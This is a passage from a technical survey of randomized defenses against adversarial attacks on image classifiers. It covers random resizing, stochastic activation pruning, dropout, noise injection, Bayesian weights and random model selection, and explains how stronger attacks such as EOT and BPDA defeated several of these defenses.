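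Huang had found in the competition that random transformations severely reduced the success of targeted attacks, even on networks he had full access to. His results probably differed from those of Athalye and colleagues because he had less computing time. The rules allowed each entry 500 seconds for 100 images, while Athalye and colleagues ran each attack until it converged, which took between 100 and 10,000 steps.

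Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) independently reached the same conclusion in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. They re-tested several published defenses with stronger attacks, including some that estimate the gradient of the loss from small random changes to the image instead of using backpropagation. Their attacks reduced the accuracy of random resizing and padding from 36% to under 1% with a budget of only 2/255.

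Both results are for the random layers alone. The competition entry combined them with an adversarially trained network, which has some robustness of its own, so the entry may have kept some accuracy under EOT, but little of that accuracy would be due to the random layers.

This kind of randomness can still make attacks harder. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) describes targeted attacks on 100 ImageNet images, with EOT used against a related defense that randomly crops and rescales the image. Under every defense tested, the attacks eventually raised the network's confidence in the wrong class to nearly 100%, but confidence rose more slowly under the randomized defenses, and the attacks needed larger perturbations than against the deterministic ones. For random resizing and padding, the added difficulty was too small to matter, since a perturbation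 of 2/255 was enough to defeat the defense.

### The same operations as an attack

Xie, Zhang and colleagues, who had invented the defense, soon used it in an attack in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018). They wanted perturbations computed on a network the attacker knows to also fool one the attacker has never seen. At each step of an iterative attack, they randomly resized and padded the image with probability 0.5 and otherwise left it unchanged. They used one pattern per step, without explicit averaging.

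Attacks built on Inception-v3 this way fooled a different network, Inception-v4, on 35.5% of images, compared with 14.8% for the same attack without the random patterns. The success rate on Inception-v3 stayed at 99.9%. The random patterns reduced overfitting to the known network, just as fresh draws in EOT reduce overfitting to particular patterns.

Random resizing has since become a standard part of transfer attacks, but *The Scissors Effect* (2026) reports that it weakens them when the attacker's own network is robust.

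### Random transformations in image segmentation

Similar results hold for semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of an image. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (Arnab, Miksik and Torr, 2017) studied Deeplab v2, a segmentation network that processes each image at 50%, 75% and 100% of its size and combines the results. The paper measured accuracy by intersection over union (IoU), the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the total area they cover.

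Their tests on single scales help explain why resizing had looked like a good defense. A perturbation built at half size did no measurable damage when the network processed the image at full size. A perturbation built at full size reduced the IoU at that size to 15.5% of its unattacked value, and one built on all three sizes together reduced it to 16.8%. One perturbation can thus work at several scales with little loss of strength. Arnab and colleagues inferred that attacks using multiple scales could beat random resizing. The 21-pattern test suggests that a few fixed scales would not be enough and the attacker should keep drawing new ones.

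Arnab and colleagues then put four other random transformations in front of the network: JPEG compression of varying quality, blur of varying width, random changes to each pixel's color, and grayscale conversion with random channel weights. They first used an iterative attack that ignored the transformation, and then an EOT attack that averaged the gradient over ten draws at each step. For JPEG compression, which is not differentiable, they added BPDA with the identity function. The table shows the IoU on images attacked with a budget of 8/255. Without any transformation, the IoU was 15.5%.

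| Random transformation | Attack that ignores it | EOT with ten draws |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 47.7% | 19.7% |
| Blur | 43.5% | 18.4% |
| Color changes | 33.5% | 15.7% |
| Conversion to gray | 25.2% | 13.6% |

Every transformation seemed to help against the first attack, and JPEG compression tripled the IoU. An attack that used ten draws per step removed nearly all of the gain. Under that attack, the network did slightly worse with grayscale conversion than with no defense.

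Arnab and colleagues concluded that JPEG compression and blur still gave a marginal benefit. For JPEG compression, part of that benefit came from a weak attack. Perturbations designed for random color changes reduced the IoU of the JPEG-protected network to 17.2%, while those designed for JPEG reduced it only to 19.7%. The JPEG attack was probably weaker because it used the identity function as a rough substitute for JPEG compression.

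## Stochastic activation pruning

Stochastic activation pruning (SAP) randomizes the activations inside the network rather than the image. Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, added it to trained networks without further training. After each layer, SAP sets a random selection of activations to zero and scales up the others to compensate.

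The motivation comes from game theory. The attacker and the defender play a zero-sum game, in which the attacker tries to raise the expected loss and the defender tries to lower it:

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{r\sim\pi,\,\delta\sim\rho}\left[L(f(x+\delta;r),y)\right]$$

The defender's policy π is a probability distribution over pruned versions of the network, and the attacker's policy ρ is a distribution over perturbations δ within the budget. The best strategy in such a game is generally random. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who always chooses rock will lose to an opponent who notices and chooses paper.

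This argument supports randomizing in general, but Dhillon and colleagues did not show that SAP's distribution solves the game. Randomizing helps only if the options have different weaknesses, as rock, paper and scissors do. If one perturbation fools nearly every pruned version of a network, choosing among the versions at random gains the defender little. The attacker in this game also knows the defender's policy and maximizes the expected loss, as EOT does.

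### The pruning rule

Let h₁, h₂, … be the activations in one layer. SAP picks units from the layer K times, with replacement, so it can pick the same unit more than once. Each pick selects unit j with probability

$$p_j = \frac{|h_j|}{\sum_i |h_i|}$$

A unit survives if SAP picks it at least once, which happens with probability

$$q_j = 1-(1-p_j)^K$$

SAP replaces the activation of a surviving unit with hⱼ/qⱼ and sets all others to zero. For a layer with activations of 6, 3 and 1 and five picks, this gives:

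| Activation | Chance per pick | Chance of surviving | Value if it survives | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.99 | 6.06 | 6 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.83 | 3.61 | 3 | 1.35 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.41 | 2.44 | 1 | 1.20 |

Large activations are therefore more likely to survive. Athalye and colleagues reverse this rule when they write that SAP drops neurons "with probability proportional to their absolute value". A later review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), describes the rule as it appears in the original algorithm.

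Dhillon and colleagues set K as a percentage of the number of units in the layer. SAP-100, the version they used most, makes as many picks as there are units. In a large layer, it keeps at most about 63% of the units, and fewer if the activations are unequal. With many more picks, nearly every active unit survives, the scaling factors approach one, and SAP behaves like the original network.

Rescaling keeps each activation's mean at its original value, because qⱼ × hⱼ/qⱼ = hⱼ. The network's mean output can still change, because later layers are nonlinear. Suppose a unit in the next layer subtracts 3 from the second activation in the table and then applies ReLU. Without SAP, its output is zero. With SAP, its output is 0.61 when the activation survives and zero otherwise, so the mean is about 0.50. Averaging SAP over many draws therefore gives a different classifier from the original network,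 although the two may be similar.

### The original experiments

The main experiments used a ResNet-20 that classified 89.8% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. SAP-100 reduced clean accuracy to 83.3%. To classify an image, Dhillon and colleagues averaged the network's output over several forward passes, each with a new draw. *Stochastic Security* argues that evaluators should judge every stochastic defense by its averaged classifier, using enough forward passes to approximate it closely.

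Most of the attacks were FGSM, with the gradient averaged over 100 draws. FGSM reduced the undefended network's accuracy to 66.3% with a budget of one brightness level out of 255, and to 56.4% with two levels. Dhillon and colleagues reported that SAP-100 was more accurate than the undefended network by 12.2 percentage points at one level, 16.3 at two and 12.8 at four, but 5.2 points less accurate at 16.

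They also tried an iterative attack that averaged ten draws per step. The table shows accuracy under this attack, including a version in which the attacker computed the perturbation on the undefended network and then submitted the image to SAP-100.

| Budget (brightness levels) | Undefended network | SAP-100, attacked with its own gradients | SAP-100, attacked with the undefended network's gradients |
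|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.8% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| 1 | 66.3% | 82.0% | 75.2% |
| 2 | 50.1% | 80.2% | 67.0% |
| 4 | 31.0% | 76.7% | 50.8% |

With a perturbation budget of four levels, an attacker who ignored the defense lowered accuracy far more than one who differentiated through it. Dhillon and colleagues noticed this and explained that iterative attacks on SAP were noisier and took much more computation. Their explanation implies that the 76.7% measured the difficulty of computing a good gradient, and that SAP's true robust accuracy at this budget was at most 50.8%.

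Another warning sign was that the one-step attack beat the iterative one. With a budget of two brightness levels, FGSM with 100 draws reduced SAP-100's accuracy to 72.7%, while the iterative attack with ten draws per step reduced it only to 80.2%. The iterative attack moved each pixel by one level per step and took only as many steps as the budget had levels. With at most four steps, random errors had little chance to cancel, and a pixel reached the edge of the four-level budget only if all four gradient signs agreed.

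Athalye and colleagues criticized the original tests for taking a single step and argued that the gradient from one draw is ineffective against a randomized network. The first criticism applies to most of the tests. A single full-budget step follows the gradient at the original image and cannot correct its direction as the loss surface curves. But Dhillon and colleagues had themselves derived the attack on the expected loss, and they used up to 1,000 draws to estimate its gradient. More draws strengthened the attack, but even with 1,000, SAP-100 outperformed the undefended network at budgets of one and two levels.

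Computing time helps explain why they did not combine many draws with many steps. One backward pass for 512 images took about 20 seconds on eight graphics processors, so a single step with 1,000 draws took about six hours.

Dhillon and colleagues also combined SAP with adversarial training. Under FGSM, the combination performed about as well as adversarial training alone at small budgets and nearly eight points better at 16 and 32 levels. They also added SAP to networks that play Atari games. Without an attack, scores fell by between 4.5% and 65.8%. Under attack, they were usually higher than the undefended network's scores, in one case by 3,426%, though a relative gain that large may mainly reflect an undefended score close to zero.

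### The 2018 attack and its correction

Athalye and colleagues rebuilt SAP on a larger CIFAR-10 network with 95% clean accuracy and attacked it with PGD. At each step, they summed the gradients from ten draws, which gives the same signs as averaging them. They also had to fix exploding gradients caused by dividing by numbers close to zero. Accuracy fell to 9% with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.015, or about four brightness levels, and to 0% with a budget of 0.031. At the larger budget, fewer than 10% of images received the correct label even once in ten tries.

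These figures do not apply to SAP as Dhillon and colleagues designed it, because the rebuilt version had a flaw that weakened the defense. Dhillon and Carlini later reported this flaw and found that the 2018 attack was not effective against a correct implementation. They then used BPDA, running SAP normally on the forward pass but omitting the pruning on the backward pass, which reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

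The conclusion that SAP is not robust therefore still holds, but SAP is a poor example of EOT defeating a randomized defense. The observation that ten draws give useful gradients against SAP also comes from the faulty version.

### Random gradients and unstable gradients

SAP interferes with gradients in two ways that call for different remedies. The first is the ordinary randomness between draws, which averaging reduces.

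The second is the division by the survival probability qⱼ, which can be extremely small. Suppose the layer in the example has a fourth activation of 0.01. With five picks, it survives about 0.5% of the time, and when it does, SAP enlarges it to about 2. The rescaled value stays moderate, but its derivative is harder to compute. The derivative of hⱼ/qⱼ with respect to hⱼ, with the set of survivors held fixed, is

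$$\frac{1}{q_j} - \frac{h_j}{q_j^2}\,\frac{\partial q_j}{\partial h_j}$$

For the activation of 0.01, this is about 200.6 − 200.0 = 0.6. Both terms grow without limit as the activation shrinks, and rounding error soon obscures the small difference between them. In single precision, which stores about seven significant digits, the computed survival probability becomes exactly zero once pⱼ falls below about 3 in 100 million. Dividing by it then returns infinity or an undefined value.

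Many activations are exactly zero after ReLU, so code that computes the scaling factor for every unit before deciding which to keep would often produce undefined values. One such value can make the gradient unusable for the whole image.

Taking more draws does not fix this instability and can make it worse, because each extra draw may add an undefined or enormous value to the average.

Ordinary backpropagation can give the wrong average gradient even when the arithmetic is exact, because it ignores how the image affects which units survive. SAP preserves each activation's mean, so raising an activation slightly raises the mean of its rescaled value by the same amount, and the correct slope is 1. Backpropagation through the formula above instead gives an average slope of 0.97 for the activation of 6, 0.70 for 3, 0.28 for 1 and about 0.003 for 0.01.

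The attacker could instead treat qⱼ as a constant when computing the gradient. The average slope is then correct, but for the activation of 0.01, the slope is about 200 on 0.5% of draws and zero on the rest. The unit has only about a 5% chance of surviving even once in ten draws.

BPDA avoids both problems. It leaves the pruning out of the backward pass, so the slope is 1 on every draw, with no division and no random zeros. This is only an approximation for a deep network, because the later layers are nonlinear, but it was accurate enough to break the defense. BPDA also keeps the pruning in the forward pass, so the attacker can adjust to its effects, which is not possible in an attack that only transfers perturbations from the undefended network.

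Since BPDA removes the randomness and the instability together, its success does not show which of them protected SAP more.

The comparisons in the original paper suggest that ordinary noise does not fully explain SAP's results. Dhillon and colleagues tried other sources of randomness, including dropout and Gaussian noise on the weights or activations, and none gave comparable protection. Applying SAP's sampling rule to the weights also gave no evident gain in robustness. Because the weights don't change with the image, this version is random but avoids the derivative of qⱼ that causes trouble in SAP. They called it an open question why SAP worked when the other methods did not. Faulty gradients are a plausible answer, although these variants also differ from SAP in how much noise they add.

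### Later tests

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching*, compared SAP with other randomized defenses, including their own. They added SAP to a small CIFAR-10 network, between two fully connected layers near the output. Averaged over several perturbation budgets, PGD failed on 29.4% of images against the SAP network and 29.2% against the undefended one. At a budget of 8/255, PGD succeeded on every image.

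Averaging the gradient over ten draws made the attack only slightly stronger. Turning the pruning off while computing the perturbation worked about as well and needed only one gradient per step. This resembles the transfer attack in the original paper, which was also stronger than the attack that used SAP's own gradients.

Wang and colleagues attacked a network that applied SAP at only one point, which hardly changed the network. Clean accuracy was 79.16%, compared with 79.17% without pruning, and the gradient varied much less between draws than it did with the other randomized defenses. The test therefore provides little evidence about SAP applied throughout a network, as Dhillon and colleagues used it.

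Gao and colleagues later reported that PGD with one draw per step broke SAP on every image in 500 steps. They reran the code released with the 2018 attack, so they probably tested the same faulty version.

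## Dropout and noise inside the network at inference time

During training, dropout switches off each hidden unit with a fixed probability, using a new random selection, or mask, each time. This reduces overfitting by discouraging units from relying too heavily on one another. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training and rescale the weights to compensate. If they leave it on, the network becomes a randomized classifier whose output depends on the mask drawn. Unlike stochastic activation pruning, dropout does not favor units with large activations when choosing which to keep.

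Researchers have used dropout at inference time to detect adversarial examples, by checking whether the network's predictions for an input change from one dropout mask to another. They have also used it to defend the classifier directly, by making its gradients random. Later defenses replaced dropout with Gaussian noise in the layers or weights.

### Detecting attacks by disagreement between masks

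In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017), Feinman, Curtin and colleagues assumed that adversarial images lie outside the region of pixel space that natural images occupy. A network has little training data there, so its outputs should be uncertain. Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani had shown that a network trained with dropout approximates a Bayesian model, which keeps a probability distribution over many possible functions. The spread of the network's outputs across different dropout masks estimates that model's uncertainty.

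The detector runs the network T times with different masks. If ŷₜ is the list of class scores from run t, the uncertainty is

$$U(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert\hat{y}_t\rVert^2 - \left\lVert\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat{y}_t\right\rVert^2$$

which is the sum of the variances of the class scores. For example, suppose that there are two classes. If half of the masks give scores of 0.95 and 0.05 and the other half give 0.85 and 0.15, U is 0.005. If half give 0.9 and 0.1 and the others give 0.3 and 0.7, U is 0.18. The detector rejects any input whose U exceeds a threshold.

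Feinman and colleagues used 50 dropout masks and combined U with a density estimate, which measures how closely an image's activations in the last hidden layer resemble those of training images in the predicted class. On MNIST, a handwritten-digit dataset, the combination achieved an ROC-AUC of 92.6%, which is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen adversarial image higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The harmless images included some with ordinary random noise.

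Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested the dropout detector on its own, with 30 masks and a threshold of 0.02. On MNIST, it caught 96% of the images produced by two simple attacks while rejecting fewer than 1% of natural images. When the attacker ignored the detector, it also caught 75% of the images from the stronger C&W attack on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

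Carlini and Wagner then attacked the classifier and detector together. They merged the two into one function with an extra class, "adversarial", which the function outputs whenever U exceeds the threshold. This approach had defeated other detectors, but the dropout detector still caught 60% of the images. They traced the failure to their objective, which combined U, computed from softmax probabilities, with the network's raw outputs. No single weighting suited both, so gradient descent performed poorly.

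The next attack sampled several dropout masks and looked for one perturbation that fooled the network under all of them. It succeeded 98% of the time. The attack needs no separate term for the detector, because its score U measures only how much the network's outputs differ between masks. If nearly every mask gives the same wrong class with high confidence, U is as low as it would be for a natural image.

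The perturbations behind this success rate may be larger than those that fool an undefended network, because the C&W attack has no fixed budget and fooling many masks at once generally requires a larger change than fooling one network. Carlini and Wagner also defeated the density estimate on MNIST, but the mean ℓ2 distortion rose from 2.05 to 3.81, large enough for people to begin to notice it. On CIFAR-10, the density estimate was useless even against an attacker who ignored it, since 80% of adversarial images scored as more typical of their class than the originals did.

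### Dropout as a direct defense

Defensive Dropout, a method from 2018, keeps dropout on at inference to make the classifier itself harder to attack. The strength of such a defense depends on how many draws the attacker uses, and one might expect it to depend also on how many the defender averages before answering. Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, analyzed the two numbers separately. They started with a linear classifier that averages its scores over several draws. Let m be its margin, the score of the correct class minus that of a rival class, and let g be the gradient of that margin. An attack with perturbation δ fails to make the rival win exactly when

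$$m > \lVert g\rVert\,\lVert\delta\rVert\cos\alpha$$

where α is the angle between δ and −g, the direction in which the margin falls fastest. The attacker computes δ from one set of draws, but the defense uses another set for its answer, so the two directions usually differ.

If the attacker averages more draws, δ moves closer to the average best direction and the angle shrinks. When Däubener and Fischer increased the attacker's draws from one to 100, accuracy under attack fell for every network they tested. Most of these tests used a single gradient step, but the pattern also held for PGD with 100 steps.

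Averaging more draws for the answer also shrinks the angle between its gradient and the attack. This usually doesn't weaken the defense, because the gradient of the averaged margin becomes shorter too. Suppose there are two equally likely draws. Under both, the margin falls by 1 for each unit the input moves to the right. For each unit the input moves up, the margin falls by 3 under one draw and rises by 3 under the other. An attacker who averages the two gradients moves the input to the right. An answer from one draw has a gradient of length 3.2 at an angle of 72° to the attack, while an answer that averages both draws has a gradient of length 1 at an angle of zero. In both cases, the attack lowers the margin by 1 per unit.

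Averaging predictions over many random draws barely changed accuracy under attack in most of the networks tested. On CIFAR-10, a network that dropped units with probability 0.6 was 47.2% accurate under attack when it answered from one draw and 47.0% accurate when it averaged 100. Averaging raised its clean accuracy from 92.7% to 93.7%. Of the six networks, only one, which had random weights, changed by more than one percentage point under attack, rising from 44.7% to 48.0%. A defender can therefore average many draws to get more reliable answers without making the network easier to attack.

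Däubener and Fischer also concluded that an attacker can never fully overcome the randomness, because the angle stays above zero no matter how many draws the attacker uses. Their own derivation weakens this conclusion, since the 72° angle in the example gives no protection. The answer loses as much margin as it would at zero degrees. Randomness in the answer can still let an attacked image near the decision boundary get the correct label on some queries.

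Networks with more random outputs were more robust than similar networks with less random ones. For dropout, raising the drop probability from 0.3 to 0.6 increased accuracy under attack from 42.8% to 47.0%. But the network with the higher drop probability had a shorter average gradient, which would make it harder to attack even without randomness. Both attacks also used 100 draws, although attacking a noisier network requires more. The comparison therefore does not show how much of the 4.2-point gain would remain under a stronger attack.

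### Gaussian noise in the layers

*Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* (2017) proposed adding Gaussian noise inside the network. Combining several networks was already known to improve robustness, but storing a hundred copies of AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, would take 24 GB of memory. Random Self-Ensemble (RSE) uses "noise layers", which add new random values to their inputs each time the network runs, so a single set of weights can produce an unlimited number of slightly different networks.

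RSE adds noise during both training and inference but does not use adversarial training. According to *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020), RSE classifies an image by adding up the class probabilities from several runs and choosing the class with the highest total, which is the mean-score rule.

According to the original paper, the noise level should control how often attacks succeed, because most attacks compute or estimate a gradient. This reasoning alone does not establish robustness, but training with noise could still help by making the network produce similar outputs for slightly different inputs.

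A later paper co-written by some of the same researchers described RSE as about as robust as adversarial training. *Parametric Noise Injection* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2018) listed RSE's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD as 40%, compared with 46.1% for an adversarially trained network. The two networks had different architectures, so the defense may not explain the whole gap.

### Bayesian networks with random weights

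The later paper, *Adv-BNN* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2018), moved the noise from the layers to the weights and added adversarial training. A Bayesian neural network learns a probability distribution for its weights. In Adv-BNN, each weight is

$$w_i = \mu_i + e^{s_i} z_i$$

where zᵢ is a new draw from a standard normal distribution. Training adjusts both the mean μᵢ and the standard deviation e^{sᵢ}, so the network has twice as many parameters as an ordinary one. The training objective is

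$$\max_{\mu,s}\left\{\sum_i \min_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_{w}\left[\log p(y_i\mid x_i+\delta_i,w)\right] - \mathrm{KL}(q_{\mu,s}\,\Vert\,p)\right\}$$

The inner minimum makes this adversarial training, because it selects the perturbation that most reduces the average log-probability of the correct label. The KL term keeps the learned weight distribution q close to a fixed Gaussian distribution p by penalizing the divergence between them.

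Liu and colleagues reported that Adv-BNN reached 45.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.035, compared with 31.1% for adversarial training alone. Clean accuracy was almost the same, at 79.7% and 80.3%. They found that a Bayesian network without adversarial training was no more robust than an undefended one, so the random weights appeared to help only when combined with adversarial training.

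Their attack drew new weights at every step but did not average several draws within a step. They argued that the noise would cancel over many steps, and accuracy hardly changed when they increased the number of steps to 1,000.

Zimmermann (2019), in *Comment on Adv-BNN*, repeated the test on STL-10, another ten-class image dataset, using the released models. He averaged the gradient over several weight draws at each step and also tuned the ordinary adversarial training more carefully. In the table, "plain" means one weight draw per step. The adversarially trained network is deterministic, so averaging makes no difference to it.

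| Network | Clean accuracy | Plain PGD, 0.035 | Averaged PGD, 0.035 | Plain PGD, 0.07 | Averaged PGD, 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 53.9% | 30.6% | – | 10.8% | – |
| Adv-BNN | 59.9% | 37.6% | 30.3% | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Adv-BNN trained with averaged gradients | 53.2% | 38.2% | 31.2% | 31.2% | 13.4% |

Liu and colleagues had reported 37.6% for Adv-BNN and 27.4% for adversarial training at the smaller budget, a gain of 10.2 points. Averaging the gradients lowered Adv-BNN's figure by 7.3 points, and tuning raised adversarial training's by 3.2, which together more than account for the gain. Adv-BNN's clean accuracy was still six points higher than the retuned network's. However, the adversarially trained network in the original paper had a higher clean accuracy than either, at 63.2%, so part of this difference comes from the retuning, which traded clean accuracy for robustness.

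Zimmermann improved his plain 150-step attack by averaging gradients within each step, but not by adding more steps. The noise had therefore not fully canceled over the course of the plain attack, probably because the steps were too large relative to the perturbation budget.

Training against the stronger attack made Adv-BNN more robust, especially at the larger budget, but reduced its clean accuracy to 53.2%. Trained this way, it slightly outperformed ordinary adversarial training, although Zimmermann noted that the choice of training settings might explain the difference. He could not test the claims for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet because of problems with the released code.

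### Noise with a learned strength

Parametric Noise Injection (PNI), the method proposed by Rakin and colleagues, also combines random weights with adversarial training. For a weight v, PNI uses

$$\tilde{v} = v + \alpha\eta, \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

where σ is the standard deviation of all the weights in that layer. The network learns α, which sets the strength of the noise, and normally uses one value of α per layer. Other versions of PNI add the noise to the input or the activations.

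Rakin and colleagues ran several comparisons that help separate the effect of the noise from that of adversarial training. They attacked a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with seven steps of PGD, using a budget of 8/255 and no averaging.

| Training and inference | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 92.1% | 0.0% |
| PNI without adversarial training | 92.1% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training alone | 83.8% | 39.1% |
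| PNI with adversarial training | 84.9% | 45.9% |
| The same PNI network with the noise switched off at inference | 85.5% | 31.5% |

Adversarial training alone accounts for 39.1 of the 45.9 points, so the noise appears to add 6.8. In the second row, ordinary training reduced α almost to zero in every layer and made the network nearly deterministic, so that result is not evidence that noise is useless without adversarial training.

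Rakin and colleagues argued that the noise worked as a regularizer, leading training to find more robust weights. If so, some of the benefit should remain when the noise is off. Instead, accuracy fell to 31.5%, well below that of adversarial training alone. The same happened in six of the seven networks of different sizes they tested. The exception was the deepest, a ResNet-56, which was 41.6% accurate with the noise off, compared with 40.1% after ordinary adversarial training. Switching off the noise may itself lower accuracy, since the network never trained without it.

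There is some evidence that noise during training can help a deterministic network. In *Faults That Fortify*, Omidi, Tahmasivand and colleagues (2026) lowered a graphics processor's voltage during training to cause small random arithmetic errors, then tested the networks at normal voltage. These networks were more accurate under PGD, both with and without adversarial training. Stochastic gradients cannot explain this result because the tested networks were deterministic. But the experiments used small networks and only PGD attacks, and the benefit was smaller for larger, deeper models.

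### How PNI passed the checklist

Rakin and colleagues considered the possibility that PNI owed its gain to stochastic gradients. To rule this out, they used the warning signs of obfuscated gradients that Athalye and colleagues had listed. They reported that PNI showed none of the five:

| Warning sign | Result reported for PNI | Why it could miss the problem |
|---|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats an iterative one | Accuracy was 54.5% under FGSM and 45.9% under PGD | Both attacks used noisy gradients from single draws |
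| An attack without access to the model beats one with full access | Perturbations transferred from another network left accuracy at about 75% | A weak transfer attack can lose even to a poor gradient attack |
| An attack with no limit on the perturbation does not always succeed | Accuracy fell to 0% as the budget grew | With a large enough budget, even a poor gradient is sufficient |
| Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed | Rakin and colleagues argued that the test did not apply | They reported no random search |
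| A larger budget does not make the attack more successful | Accuracy fell as the budget grew | A noisy attack can also benefit from a larger budget |

These signs detect gradients poor enough to make an attack fail badly or do worse than a cruder method. PNI's gradients were good enough for PGD to work, but noisy enough to weaken it. Rakin and colleagues also increased PGD to 100 steps. Accuracy stopped falling after about 40, and PNI remained more accurate than adversarial training. They took this as evidence that PNI's robustness did not come from stochastic gradients, but the experiments on Adv-BNN show that averaging gradients can still strengthen an attack after extra steps stop helping.

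Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, ran that missing test. They adversarially trained PNI networks on ImageNet and attacked them using ten-step PGD with five random restarts. For the EOT attack, they averaged 25 draws per step against a ResNet-50 trained on 100 classes, and five draws per step against DeiT-S, a transformer trained on all 1,000. The table gives results for a budget of 4/255.

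| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no noise | 78.1% | 50.9% | – |
| ResNet-50, one noise strength per layer | 82.0% | 60.6% | 44.5% |
| ResNet-50, one noise strength per weight | 79.8% | 63.4% | 48.0% |
| DeiT-S, no noise | 65.0% | 27.2% | – |
| DeiT-S, one noise strength per layer | 68.8% | 31.1% | 25.9% |

With one noise strength per layer, the ResNet-50 appeared to gain 9.7 points from PNI, but under EOT it was 6.4 points less robust than the network without noise. Popovic and colleagues tested 16 combinations of network and noise type across two budgets. All 16 were more robust than the corresponding network without noise under plain PGD but less robust under EOT.

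Noisy gradients during training may explain why PNI did worse than adversarial training alone. Adversarial training needs strong attacks, and noise weakens the attacks generated during training. The network would then become less robust but keep more clean accuracy, which matches the results in the table. Zimmermann's results also fit this explanation, since Adv-BNN became more robust and less accurate on clean images when he averaged the gradients during training.

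Popovic and colleagues relied on the original paper for the checklist results and did not repeat all five checks on their own networks. Their networks pass the comparison between one-step and iterative attacks, since PGD was stronger than FGSM in every case. Athalye and colleagues had warned that their checklist might not cover every case of masked gradients, but Popovic and colleagues cite eight papers that used it to rule out masked gradients. They recommend adding an EOT attack to the checklist, and caution that it may still miss some cases.

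## Choosing a model at random

Some defenses keep several complete classifiers and pick one at random for each query. Some of these defenses also replace their classifiers over time. Security engineers call a system that keeps switching configurations a moving target defense.

Picking one model at random is different from averaging the outputs of all of them. Averaging produces a single deterministic classifier, so a given attacked image either fools it every time or never does. With random choice, the image succeeds whenever the chosen model is one it fools. Suppose there are two classes and two models, and the models give the correct class of an attacked image scores of 0.3 and 0.9. The mean is 0.6, so averaging gives the right answer, while random choice is wrong half the time. If the scores are 0.05 and 0.7, the mean is 0.375, so averaging is always wrong, while random choice is still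 wrong half the time.

Choosing a model at random also takes less compute than running every model in the pool, because each query runs only one, whatever the pool's size. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* gives this as a reason for interest in such defenses.

### The two-model game

Suppose models A and B both classify an image correctly. The attacker has two perturbations within the budget, one that fools only A and one that fools only B. If the defense uses A with probability p, these succeed with probabilities p and 1 − p, and the attacker uses the one more likely to succeed. The defender's best choice is p = 1/2, which limits the attacker's success rate to 50%, compared with 100% against either model alone. But if one perturbation fools both models, the attacker always succeeds and choosing at random doesn't help.

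A real test set contains a mixture of such images. The table shows how often the defense is right under the best attack on each kind.

| Kind of image | Share of images | A alone | B alone | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker can fool neither model | n | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The attacker can fool only A | a | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| The attacker can fool only B | b | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| The attacker can fool either model, but not both at once | d | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
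| One perturbation fools both | c | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robust accuracy of the fair coin is n + (a + b + d)/2. The two models used alone average n + (a + b)/2, so the coin gains d/2 over that average. It beats the better of the two models only if d is larger than the difference between a and b. For example, let n be 40%, a and b 10% each, and d 30%. Each model alone is then 50% robust, and the coin is 65% robust. If that 30% belongs to c instead of d, the coin is 50% robust, the same as each model alone.

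Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, proved necessary and sufficient conditions for a random mixture to beat the best model in its pool. The conditions depend on the expected matching penny gap, which comes from inputs where the attacker can fool each of several models but not all of them at once. These inputs are the images in the fourth row of the two-model table.

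The size of d depends on how well perturbations transfer between the models. If they transfer well, most of the vulnerable images belong in the last row. Poor transfer is weaker evidence that few of them do, because an attack aimed at A alone doesn't search for a perturbation that also fools B and can miss one that exists.

### MTDeep

Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2017), in *MTDeep*, used game theory to set the probability of each network. Their model is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. The defender fixes the probabilities. The attacker knows the networks, can infer the probabilities by watching the system, and picks the perturbation that fools the mixture most often. Other users submit ordinary images. If α is the probability that a user is an attacker, the defender chooses probabilities xₙ to maximize

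$$\alpha\,\min_{u}\sum_n x_n\,(100-e_{n,u}) + (1-\alpha)\sum_n x_n c_n$$

where eₙ,ᵤ is the percentage of images on which attack u fools network n, and cₙ is the network's clean accuracy.

For MNIST, Sengupta and colleagues trained a convolutional network, a multilayer perceptron and a recurrent network. They built one set of FGSM perturbations for each network, with a budget of 0.3. The table gives the percentage of images misclassified. The last two rows are weighted averages of the first three.

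| Network that classifies | Perturbations for the convolutional network | For the perceptron | For the recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 88.4% | 52.5% | 25.4% |
| Perceptron | 63.6% | 98.0% | 61.9% |
| Recurrent | 64.3% | 75.9% | 90.4% |
| Equal probabilities | 72.1% | 75.5% | 59.2% |
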